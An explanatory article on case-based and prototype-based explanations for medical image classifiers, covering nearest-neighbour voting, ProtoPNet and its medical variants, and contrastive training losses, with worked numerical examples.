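# Case-based explanations for medical image classifiers: diagnosis by similarity to training examples

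## What it means to explain a diagnosis by similar cases

A case-based explanation justifies a computer model's output by showing labelled examples that the model treats as similar to the input. In medical imaging, the input is a scan, an X-ray or a photograph of tissue; the output is usually a diagnosis; and the examples are images of earlier patients with recorded diagnoses. Researchers have proposed such explanations to help doctors check software that would otherwise give only a diagnosis.

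*Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Classification Via a Contrastive Diffusion Autoencoder* (Ijishakin, Abdulaal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classifies one horizontal slice of a magnetic resonance (MR) brain scan as either Alzheimer's disease or healthy. Beside a slice that it classifies as Alzheimer's disease, the program displays the three most similar slices from its training images and a map of the differences between the new slice and the closest of the three. A radiologist can compare the four slices and consider whether they are alike in the ways that matter for the disease.

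A program that assigns inputs to a fixed set of classes is a classifier. This one begins with an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The list is the image's latent vector, and the latent space is the space in which the program compares such lists. Two images count as similar when their latent vectors have a high cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

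which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. To classify a new slice, the program finds the K stored images whose vectors are most similar to the new one and outputs the commonest label among them. This is a nearest-neighbour vote. With K = 7, the setting that Ijishakin and colleagues used, five neighbours with Alzheimer's disease outvote two healthy ones. The display shows the closest three of the seven.

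The archive is the stored set of labelled images, and a reference case is any example the program compares with the input. Here the reference cases are whole scans of real people. In other designs they are patches of images, or prototypes that each represent many examples of a class.

### Other things a program could show

Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023) observe in *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* that doctors already explain their decisions to one another by pointing to similar patients. But similar cases are only one kind of explanation that could accompany a diagnosis, and other kinds suit different questions.

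A heatmap colours each region of the patient's own image by how much it contributed to the classifier's output, to show the radiologist where the evidence lies. If the colour sits over one temporal lobe, the radiologist still cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the lobe's size, its brightness or a fault in the recording. Patrício and colleagues add that heatmaps can be unreliable, since they often highlight the same regions regardless of the class being explained.

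Concept scores suit a radiologist who wants to know which findings the diagnosis is based on. The network first estimates features that doctors have names for, such as how far the fluid-filled cavities of the brain have widened, and then computes the diagnosis from those estimates. In some designs, the doctor can correct a score and watch the diagnosis change. However, most such networks require somebody to mark the concepts on training images, which is laborious.

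A counterfactual image is a copy of the patient's own scan, changed just enough to move the classifier's output to the other class. It helps answer what would have to be different about this brain for the classifier to label it healthy. Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, make such images with the same type of generative model that Ijishakin and colleagues used. The result can look like a real scan, but it doesn't show any real patient's brain.

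A case-based explanation draws its evidence from outside the patient's image. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, distinguish asking which features matter from asking which past patients the current one resembles. The reference cases are real images with real diagnoses, so a radiologist can read them with the skills she already has. However, nothing in them marks where the similarity lies. Two brain scans can be alike in the width of the ventricles, the shape of the skull or the graininess of the image, and the viewer has to work out which of these similarities led to the match.

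Some systems combine more than one kind of explanation. *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification* (2021) describes a tool that retrieves similar MR images of glioma, a type of brain tumour, and draws lines between the matching features of each pair.

### Built-in and post hoc explanations

A black-box classifier outputs a class without showing reasons that a person can follow. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count a model as a black box if its formula is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Image classifiers are usually complicated enough to qualify. Ijishakin and colleagues imagine a radiologist who strongly disagrees with her software's prediction that a benign tumour will turn malignant. They argue that the prediction is useless to her without an explanation,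 because she has no clear reason to trust it over her own reading.

An explanation by similar cases can be post hoc or built in. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a trained model. In the glioma tool, a trained network classifies the image, and a nearest-neighbour search then finds atlas images that produce similar activity in the network's hidden layers (the layers between input and output). A built-in explanation is part of the computation that produces the output. In the Alzheimer's classifier, the diagnosis is the result of a vote among the stored scans most similar to the new one.

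Post hoc explanations and those built into the classifier can look identical on screen, with a patient's scan shown beside a row of similar scans. Their supporters disagree about what a viewer may infer from the row. Post hoc methods are convenient because many of them work on any network and leave its accuracy unchanged. But in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) object that one can easily construct several convincing but conflicting post hoc explanations for a single output, none of them the correct reason for it. They wanted explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes". Such explanations are usually called faithful, meaning that they report what actually determined the output.

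Rudin and colleagues go further and argue that explaining a black box can do harm by misdescribing the model or giving it undeserved authority. They would replace it with an interpretable model, whose reasoning people can follow. They claim only that such a model lets people decide whether to trust it, and people may well decide not to.

### From case-based reasoning to learned latent spaces

Case-based reasoning entered artificial intelligence through theories of human memory. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar earlier situation and reusing knowledge of it. In one of their examples, a patient reminds a physician of someone he treated two weeks earlier, and he reuses that diagnosis and treatment. They require that the important symptoms caused the reminding, rather than something like the patient's hair colour.

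Aamodt and Plaza trace case-based reasoning to Roger Schank's 1982 work on how being reminded of past experiences guides problem solving. A year later Janet Kolodner, in Schank's group at Yale, described CYRUS, which Aamodt and Plaza consider the first system that might be called a case-based reasoner. It stored the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State, and answered questions about them. Later systems dealt with law, heart failure and faults in machinery.

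A full case-based reasoner finds a similar past case, uses it to suggest a solution, evaluates that solution and stores the new experience. Typical systems also adapt the old solution to the new case and draw on general knowledge of the field. By this standard, today's image classifiers are a limited version of case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza do not consider a list of numbers with a class label a typical case, and they classify methods that work from such lists separately, as instance-based reasoning.

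The image classifiers kept the retrieval step of case-based reasoning, which is commonly done with a nearest-neighbour search. The search becomes a classifier when it uses the neighbours' labels as its answer. Its success depends on how similarity is defined. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, a survey of systems that pair a neural network with a case-based reasoner, point to the weights that the search gives to each feature. A search that weights hair colour heavily will return patients with similar hair colour, even if they don't have the same disease.

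In 1999 two groups used neural networks to measure the similarity between cases. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used a network trained to predict death from pneumonia. To explain a prediction, they computed the Euclidean distance between the network's hidden-layer activations for the new patient and those for every patient in the training set, then presented the nearest patients. Keane and Kenny note that the paper reported no detailed results or user trials. In South Korea, Shin and Park also combined networks with case-based reasoners that year, but used the networks to weight the input features. One of their measures set a feature to zero, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training set.

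Irish researchers took up the problem in the 2000s, apparently unaware of the Korean work. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, wanted weights that fitted the individual case. They varied the case's features slightly, collected the network's output for each variant, fitted a linear model to the results and used its coefficients as weights in the search for similar cases. The same group came to doubt that the nearest case is the best one to show. If a program estimates that a drinker is over the legal alcohol limit, a similar person who drank less and was still over the limit is a stronger argument than someone almost identical. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, recommended choosing cases for their usefulness as explanations and warned that users may not see why a case is relevant.

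None of this changed the network itself. From 2017, researchers began training the latent space and the comparison with cases together. The practical reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that nearest-neighbour classification tends to do poorly on raw pixels. Shifting the brain in an image by a few pixels changes most of the pixel values, although nothing about the patient has changed. A network can learn a space in which such differences matter little, and if it classifies images by their distances to cases in that space, the cases become part of the model. Caruana and colleagues had also compared patients by a network's internal activity, but they made the comparison after the network had been trained to predict deaths.

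In *GRAPE*, Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) list faults they aim to repair in existing prototype-based medical classifiers, such as treating findings as independent of each other and needing full retraining for every new finding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a guide for the field that analyses tissue images by computer, recommends that developers measure whether pathologists agree that the prototypes are relevant. Such evidence has long been scarce. Fewer than five of the papers that Keane and Kenny examined adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

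### The claim and its four premises

Ijishakin and colleagues claim that their classifier has accuracy comparable to black-box approaches and gives explanations that humans can interpret. Rudin and colleagues argue more broadly that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The promise for medical images is that clinicians can check a case-based classifier's decisions without giving up the accuracy of a black box. This promise rests on four premises.

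1. The case-based classifier is as accurate as a black-box classifier on the same task.
2. The cases on display really determine the output.
3. What the model counts as similar matches the signs of disease that clinicians recognise.
4. Clinicians who see the cases accept right outputs and reject wrong ones more often than they would without them.

The conclusion depends on every one of these. Without the first, clinicians get diagnoses they can check, but from a less accurate classifier. If a black box misdiagnoses 50 patients in a thousand and the case-based classifier misdiagnoses 100, clinicians must catch half of the case-based classifier's errors, and overrule none of its correct outputs, just to match the black box's unaided accuracy.

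Without the second premise, the radiologist may agree that the three scans resemble her patient's when the diagnosis came from some other property of the image that the scans do not reflect. She would then be judging how well the system retrieves similar scans, not how it reached the diagnosis.

The third can fail even when the second holds. Suppose that most of the Alzheimer's scans in an archive came from one make of scanner. The encoder might place images from that scanner close together. The neighbours would then still decide the vote, but through a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. This is the physician's hair-colour problem again, except that the radiologist cannot ask the encoder which features made the scans similar. She sees that the neighbours all show shrunken brains and may well conclude that they were matched on the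 shrinkage.

The fourth premise is that clinicians rely on the model appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Even if the classifier is accurate and its cases are faithful and medically sensible, clinicians could accept any row of plausible scans or ignore the scans altogether. Simply increasing their trust in the model would not be enough, because they would accept its errors along with its correct outputs.

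The second and third premises still matter even if the fourth is true and clinicians do catch more errors with the cases in view. A hospital that has measured this gain on its own patients has some reason not to worry about how the cases help. But a row of labelled scans can help as a textbook does, by reminding a doctor what the disease looks like, so that she improves her own diagnosis without checking the model's. That kind of help doesn't reveal when the classifier moves to a hospital with different scanners and starts to fail for reasons that the displayed cases never reflected.

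## Whole images, prototypes and image parts as reference cases

To judge whether the displayed cases determine a diagnosis, or match the signs that clinicians look for, one has to know what the cases are and how the classifier uses them in its calculation. The Alzheimer's classifier of Ijishakin and colleagues uses whole scans of real people. Other classifiers compare the patient's image with a synthetic image, a small piece of an old scan, or an old scan that illustrates one grade of one finding.

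### What each kind lets a reader inspect

A whole training image is the simplest reference case. It comes from a real patient, so the radiologist can look up whatever else the archive holds about that person. But the most similar training images change with every new input, so she learns about the classifier one patient at a time. To know in advance which images it might show her, she would have to look through the entire archive.

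A whole-image prototype represents many training images, and a classifier usually keeps only a few for each class. A radiologist can therefore look at all of them before the classifier is used on patients. *XProtoNet* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls the set of prototypes a global explanation, because it shows what the model treats as typical of each class. The comparison of a single patient's image with the prototypes is a local explanation.

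A part prototype represents a region of an image. The classifier can display it beside the best-matching region of the new image, so the radiologist can check the location of the match as well as its appearance. She may find that the edge of the new breast mass does look like the edge shown in the prototype, or that the classifier matched the prototype to healthy tissue.

Even then she doesn't know whether the two patches matched in brightness, texture or outline. An attribute prototype narrows this down because it represents one value of one named finding, such as a lung nodule with a very spiky surface, so she knows which feature of the images to compare.

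A classifier can combine these kinds of reference case. In *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes*, Santiago, Correia and colleagues compare each skin image with prototypes of whole images and of patches.

### Learned prototypes of whole images

The network that Li and colleagues designed in 2017 begins with an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns an image into a latent vector and a decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. In their main experiment, on handwritten digits, the encoder turned the 784 pixels of each image into 40 numbers.

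The network also stores fifteen prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers that starts out random. For a new image with latent vector $z$, a prototype layer computes the squared distance $\|z-p_j\|^2$ to every prototype $p_j$. For each class, the next layer multiplies each distance by a learned weight specific to that prototype and class, then adds up the results. A softmax function then turns the class totals into probabilities that sum to 1.

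Because the prototype layer outputs distances rather than similarities, a prototype supports its class through a large negative weight. The prototype that looks like a 0, for example, had a weight of −25.66 for the class "0", so the farther an image is from this prototype, the lower its score for "0". In the simplest version, with one prototype per class and each prototype's weight for its own class fixed at −1, the network outputs the class of the nearest prototype.

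Training adjusts the autoencoder, the prototypes and the weights together, to minimise a loss with four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2 .$$

$E$ is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, and $R$ is the average squared difference between each image and its reconstruction. The constants $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last three terms count. The two terms that concern the prototypes are

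$$R_1=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\min_i\|p_j-f(x_i)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_j\|f(x_i)-p_j\|^2 ,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the latent vector of training image $i$, $m$ is the number of prototypes and $n$ the number of images. $R_1$ is small when every prototype lies near some training image, and $R_2$ is small when every training image lies near some prototype.

Li and colleagues tested these terms on pictures of cars seen from eleven angles. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without $R_2$, some prototypes were nearly alike, and the set did not cover the range of angles.

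The decoder turns a prototype's 40 numbers into an image. This image is a reconstruction, not a training image, and it tends to lose detail. The decoded cars all had the same average colour, and the prototypes from an experiment on clothing lacked stripes and collars. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned which features matter. That is plausible for a car's colour when the task is to identify its angle. In a scan, though, a detail might be missing because it wasn't needed for classification or because the decoder couldn't reproduce it, and one can't tell which from the image alone.

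The weights can also differ from what the pictures suggest. One digit prototype looks like a 2, but its weights for the classes "7" and "8" (−4.82 and −4.14) are stronger than its weight for "2" (−2.69). To understand what this prototype does, a reader needs the weight table as well as the picture.

### Part prototypes: ProtoPNet

The decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for photographs of natural scenes, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) dropped it in *This Looks Like That*. They made each prototype represent part of an image and copied it from features the encoder had computed from a real training image. They tested this design, called ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), on photographs of 200 bird species.

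ProtoPNet's encoder keeps track of location. It turns a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, with a separate latent vector for each cell. A prototype is a single vector of the same length, and each species has ten of them. The network measures the squared distance $d^2$ between a prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity score:

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and natural logarithms, a perfect match scores 9.21, while squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 4 score about 2.40, 0.69 and 0.22. Because the score rises steeply for very close matches and differs little among poor ones, one excellent match can outweigh several moderate ones.

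For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score in the grid. For each class, it then multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

Suppose a tiny version of the network sorts breast masses into spiculated ones, which have spikes radiating from the edge, and circumscribed ones, which have a clear, smooth edge. It has two spiculated prototypes and one circumscribed prototype. In a new mammogram, the cells closest to the spiculated prototypes lie at squared distances of 0.1 and 1, and the cell closest to the circumscribed prototype lies at 4. The class totals are

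$$\text{spiculated: } 2.40+0.69-0.5\times0.22\approx 2.98,$$
$$\text{circumscribed: } 0.22-0.5\times2.40-0.5\times0.69\approx -1.32 .$$

Softmax turns this gap of 4.30 into a probability of about 99% for "spiculated". The program can display the pair of patches behind each number in the sum. Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, in which the bird's head matches a prototypical head with a score of 6.499 and its wing matches a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392.

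Training has three stages, which the developer can repeat. In the first, the class weights stay fixed while the encoder and the prototypes change, so as to minimise the classification error plus two further terms:

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\in \text{own class}}\ \min_{z}\|z-p_j\|^2,\qquad
\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\in\text{other classes}}\ \min_{z}\|z-p_j\|^2 ,$$

where $z$ runs over the cells of training image $i$. The clustering term Clst is small when every image has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class. The separation term Sep carries a minus sign, so it falls as the cells move away from the prototypes of other classes. Together they discourage a prototype that would fit every class equally well, such as a patch of sky. A few background prototypes appear anyway, and Chen and colleagues remove them automatically, because their nearest training patches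 come from a mixture of species.

After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that may not come from any image. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest cell vector from any training image of the same class. The prototype is then identical to the vector of one cell in a known training image, and the program can show that image.

Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change the network's outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a short way and the totals of the top two classes are at least $2m'\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$ apart. Here $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. The product inside the logarithm always exceeds 2, so with ten prototypes per class the gap must exceed 13.8, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one between the two classes. The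 theorem does not cover predictions less certain than that, so one has to measure accuracy again after projection.

The third stage adjusts only the class weights. It pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted fewer arguments of the form "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a jay". With the negative weights at zero, the totals in the mammogram example become 3.09 and 0.22, and the probability of "spiculated" drops to about 95%.

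To choose which pixels to display, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. This rectangle is an estimate of where the match lies. The program uses the cell's vector, not the rectangle, to calculate the distance.

### Findings that vary in size

Most photographs in the bird experiment were cropped around the bird, so a head or a wing took up a similar share of each picture. Findings in a chest X-ray vary far more in size. Recognising an enlarged heart requires seeing the whole heart, while a nodule may be a small spot. When Kim and colleagues ran a ProtoPNet-style model with three patch sizes, the largest patches did slightly better than the others on enlarged hearts and clearly worse on nodules.

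XProtoNet, their replacement, first predicts where the sign of a disease would appear. For each prototype, it computes an occurrence map $M$, which gives every location $u$ in the image a value between 0 and 1. It then adds up the latent vectors $F_u$ of all locations with those values as weights:

$$v=\sum_u M_u F_u .$$

The result is one vector, whatever the size of the region, and the model compares it with the prototype by cosine similarity. Each disease has three prototypes and its own yes-or-no output, since a patient can have several diseases at once. One penalty grows with the sum of a map's values, to keep the map from covering more of the image than necessary. A second penalty applies when resizing the image doesn't resize the map to match.

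Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an X-ray of a patient whose heart is not enlarged. The fixed-patch prototype for an enlarged heart showed only part of a heart, and its similarity to this X-ray was 0.775 on a scale from −1 to 1. XProtoNet's prototype covered almost the whole heart, and its similarity was below zero. One X-ray is little evidence of how often this happens, but the size of a heart is hard to judge from a piece of its wall.

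Researchers have criticized prototypes for covering too much of a retinal image and for covering too little. *This actually looks like that* (2024) reports that a ProtoPNet trained to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, learned prototypes that covered nearly the entire retina. The cause is the receptive field, the area of the input image that can influence one cell's vector. In a deep network, this area can be far larger than the cell. The remedy was an encoder with a small receptive field, so that each prototype depends only on a small patch of fixed size.

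*PiPViT* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that well-known prototype methods learn fragments too small to be useful in medicine, where the extent of a lesion matters as well as its presence. Its encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes each patch's vector using information from the others. This lets the prototypes approximate the full extent of a lesion in optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sections of the retina. The model trains on labels for whole images, so nobody has to outline lesions.

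The two remedies conflict. A small receptive field ensures that a patch's vector comes from the displayed patch, but it splits a large lesion into pieces. The vectors in a vision transformer can describe a large lesion, but each may also carry information from anywhere in the scan, so the outlined region shows where the matching vectors are but not everything that influenced them.

In *FPN-IAIA-BL*, Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) describe a breast-mass classifier with prototypes at several scales, from coarse to fine, so the user can choose the prototype size.

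### Prototypes that follow a radiologist's marks

ProtoPNet's loss does not require a prototype to show a sign of disease. When Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained ProtoPNet on mammograms in *IAIA-BL*, they found that it had high accuracy on the validation images but matched regions that were medically irrelevant to the answer.

The dataset for IAIA-BL had 1,136 images of breast masses from 484 patients, and about 500 remained after two types of margin (the edge of the mass) were excluded. A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on only 30 images. For these images, IAIA-BL adds a penalty to the loss whenever a prototype of the correct class matches anything outside the marks, or a prototype of another class matches any part of the image. For the other training images, it uses the same penalty with a rough box around the whole mass in place of the marks.

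IAIA-BL also averages the best 5% of matches for each prototype, or 9 of the 196 cells in its grid, instead of keeping only the single best match as ProtoPNet does, because spikes or blurring usually appear at several points along a margin. The averages give three scores, for spiculated, indistinct and circumscribed margins, and a last layer computes the probability of cancer from these scores alone. Barnett and colleagues train this layer only after the rest of the model is finished, so that the cancer labels can't influence what the margin prototypes represent.

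A radiologist can thus follow the output in two steps, from the matched patches to the type of margin and from the margin to the risk of cancer, and can reject either step. However, the marks guide the prototypes only during training. On a new mammogram, a prototype can still match healthy tissue, so the radiologist has to check where the match lies.

### Prototypes for named attributes

IAIA-BL attaches its prototypes to one finding, the margin. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2023) extends this to eight findings, so the user doesn't have to guess which feature makes an example similar.

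The Proto-Caps model classifies lung nodules from computed tomography (CT) scans. It was trained on a public collection in which up to four experts had scored each nodule for likelihood of malignancy and for attributes such as roundness, sharpness of margin and spiculation. Proto-Caps encodes a nodule as eight vectors of 16 numbers each, called capsules, and training ties each capsule to one attribute.

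Each possible value of an attribute has two prototypes, so spiculation, which runs from 1 to 5, has ten, and the eight attributes together have 80. During training, clustering and separation terms much like ProtoPNet's pull a nodule's capsule towards the prototypes with the right value and away from the rest. Every ten rounds, the program replaces each prototype with the most similar capsule from a real nodule and stores that nodule's image.

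For a new nodule, Proto-Caps finds the nearest prototype for each attribute and outputs that prototype's value. The reader sees the prototype as a whole nodule with a label such as "spiculation 5". If the patient's nodule is smooth, the reader has reason to doubt the attribute score and perhaps the diagnosis too.

A separate layer computes the malignancy score from the eight capsules, without using the prototypes. The displayed nodules therefore determine the attribute values but not the diagnosis, although both come from the same capsules.

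### Prototypes from clustering

In all the designs described so far, training adjusts the prototypes step by step along with the rest of the network. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, found that several prototypes of a class often end up representing the same part. In one of their examples, three of the four strongest matches overlap near a bird's wing, and none covers the legs or tail.

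Another method obtains prototypes by clustering. It starts with a vision transformer that other researchers had trained on many unlabelled images, and whose patch vectors already distinguish the parts of objects. The method discards background patches and assigns each remaining patch of a class to exactly one of that class's prototypes. It chooses the assignment that maximises total similarity while giving every prototype about the same number of patches. Each prototype then moves towards the mean of its patches.

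Once the prototypes are in place, Zhu and colleagues freeze them, insert extra layers into the transformer and train only those layers and the weights given to the prototypes. Each class's score includes only that class's own prototypes, so an image's resemblance to another class doesn't change it.

A prototype computed as the mean of many patch vectors does not correspond to any single patch, so it is illustrated with the training patch closest to the mean. The reader has to trust that this patch is typical of the cluster. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, projection sets each prototype equal to the vector of the training patch that is displayed.

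Zhu and colleagues tested the method on birds, cars and dogs. The equal-shares condition could work poorly on medical images. If a class has five prototypes, each must take about a fifth of the patches, so a lesion that covers 2% of them would have to share a prototype with normal tissue, and the mean of that cluster would mostly describe the normal tissue. The background step raises a similar problem, because the tissue around a lesion is not background in the way that the sky behind a bird is.

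### A disease with no single part to point at

Brain atrophy is a loss of tissue that can affect much of the brain. The folds thin, the grooves between them widen, and the fluid-filled cavities grow. Radiologists judge atrophy by how much of these changes they see across the whole scan, so a single wide groove would not convince them.

ProtoPNet is badly suited to judging how widespread a feature is. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, describes how each prototype contributes only one number, taken from its best-matching location. For example, a prototype showing a wide groove might be compared with each cell of a 7 × 7 grid. In a healthy brain, one cell lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from the prototype and the other 48 lie at 4. In a shrunken brain, 25 cells lie at 0.1 and 24 at 4. Both brains get a score of 2.40 because the smallest distance is 0.1 in each.

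IAIA-BL averages the best-matching 5% of cells, which would be two cells here. The healthy brain would score 1.31 and the shrunken one 2.40, but a brain with just two wide grooves would also score 2.40. Averaging all 49 cells separates the two original brains well, at 0.27 and 1.33, but that score measures the whole image, so there is no best-matching part to display.

XProtoNet's occurrence map could spread over the entire brain, as it does over an enlarged heart, but cosine similarity does not depend on the length of a vector. If the map covers twice as many cells with the same features, the sum $v$ doubles in length and the similarity stays the same. The amount of atrophy can therefore affect the result only if the encoder's features already reflect it.

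With a large receptive field, the vector for a single cell of the feature map can reflect the state of much of the brain, so a ProtoPNet might detect atrophy quite accurately. But the screen would show only one patch around one groove, and the radiologist would reasonably conclude that the classification was based on that groove. A part prototype is therefore a part only in the sense that the program compares it with the vectors of single locations. Whether it represents what is visible at that location depends on the encoder.

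Whole slices, the reference cases in Ijishakin and colleagues' classifier, avoid this difficulty. The radiologist can see the shrinkage in all of them at once, but nothing marks it. An attribute prototype could direct her to it. If experts graded the training scans for atrophy, a design like Proto-Caps could keep two whole slices for each grade and show the patient's slice beside the nearest one. They might not have to grade every scan, since Gallée and colleagues found that most attribute predictions held up when only a tenth of the training nodules had attribute scores.

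## How contrastive losses teach a network which images are similar

A classifier that compares images needs a measure of similarity, whether its reference cases are whole scans, prototypes or patches. If the measure is the sum of squared differences in pixel brightness, a scan with a small lesion can be closer to the same scan without the lesion than to a slightly brighter copy of itself. Suppose two scans of 224 × 224 pixels have brightness values from 0 to 1 and differ only because one scanner makes every pixel 0.05 brighter. A viewer would hardly notice, but the squared distance is 50,176 × 0.05² ≈ 125. A lesion that covers 100 pixels can add at most 100, even if it turns black pixels white.

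A latent vector can omit differences that don't matter, but only if training gives the encoder a reason to omit them. A contrastive loss is a training objective that pulls the latent vectors of matching images together and pushes others apart. The developer decides which images match, and that decision largely determines what the classifier later treats as similar. (The "contrastive explanations" in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) are something else. They explain why a network chose one class rather than another, for example a teapot rather than a vase.)

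### Cosine and Euclidean distance

Cosine similarity, which the Alzheimer's classifier uses, compares the directions of two latent vectors. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

$$d(a,b)=\|a-b\|=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest cases. By cosine similarity, the vector (1, 0) is closer to (3, 0) than to (0.8, 0.6), with values of 1 and 0.8. By Euclidean distance, it is closer to (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.63 away, than to (3, 0), which is 2 away. Most contrastive methods avoid this problem by scaling every vector to length 1. Then $\|a-b\|^2 = 2-2\,\mathrm{sim}(a,b)$, so both measures rank the cases in the same order. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) found in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* that this scaling also improved accuracy.

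### Pairs and triplets

The simplest contrastive loss looks at two images at a time:

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\begin{cases} d^2 & \text{if the images match}\\ \max(0,\,m-d)^2 & \text{if they do not.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $m$ is a margin. Non-matching images add to the loss only when the distance between them is less than $m$. With $m=1$, two non-matching images at a distance of 0.4 add 0.36, while two at a distance of 1.2 add nothing, so the loss does not push them farther apart. Matching images add to the loss unless their vectors are identical.

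The triplet loss compares similarities instead of setting a target for each. It takes an anchor image $a$, a positive $p$ that matches it and a negative $n$ that does not:

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(a,n)-\mathrm{sim}(a,p)+m\big).$$

The positive only has to be at least $m$ more similar to the anchor than the negative is. If the margin $m$ is 0.4, a positive with similarity 0.8 and a negative with similarity 0.3 give a loss of zero, so two images of the same disease can stay some distance apart. But most randomly chosen triplets soon satisfy this condition and no longer change the network. Khosla and colleagues note that good results nearly always require searching for hard negatives, images of other classes that the network places too close to the anchor.

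### SimCLR: two altered copies of one image

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. The program makes two altered copies of every image in a training batch by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. The two copies of an image match, and all other copies in the batch are negatives. A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ copies, and the loss for copy $i$ with partner $j$ is

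$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the partner's share of the total over all the other copies, and the loss is small when that share is close to 1. In the largest batches, of 8,192 images, each copy had one positive and 16,382 negatives. The SimCLR paper calls this loss NT-Xent, but *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that later papers usually call it InfoNCE.

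The network learns to ignore whatever differs between the two copies, so the alterations determine which images it treats as similar. When Chen, Kornblith and colleagues used only one kind of alteration, the network could match the copies almost perfectly but learned poor features. They suspect that with cropping alone, the network can match the copies by colour without recognising anything in them, because two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours. Distorting the colours as well prevents this.

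Choosing distortions for medical images takes medical judgement. Distorting the colours would teach a network to ignore the colour of a mole, which dermatologists use in diagnosis. A random crop might leave out the lesion, and training would then pull a copy with the lesion towards a copy without it.

SimCLR also pushes apart scans from patients who have the same disease, because the loss ignores their labels. In a batch of 50 Alzheimer's scans and 50 healthy ones, with two augmented views of each scan, 98 of the 198 negatives for a view of an Alzheimer's scan come from other Alzheimer's scans.

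The vectors $z$ in the loss come from the projection head, a small network that processes the encoder's output and that developers discard after training. A classifier that then searches for similar cases using the encoder's vectors relies on distances that the loss shaped only indirectly.

### Temperature

The constant $\tau$ in the SimCLR loss, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the shares. Suppose an altered copy of a brain scan has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner, 0.3 with a second patient's scan and 0.1 with a third patient's.

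| Compared with | Cosine | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its partner | 0.8 | 61.9% | 99.2% |
| Second patient | 0.3 | 22.8% | 0.7% |
| Third patient | 0.1 | 15.3% | 0.1% |

The loss is $-\log 0.619\approx0.48$ at a temperature of 0.5 and $-\log 0.992\approx0.008$ at 0.1. Training pulls the two copies together with a strength equal to one minus the partner's share, divided by $\tau$, which is 0.76 at the higher temperature and 0.08 at the lower one. This comparison therefore barely changes the network at 0.1, but at 0.5 it continues to pull the copies together and push the other patients' images away.

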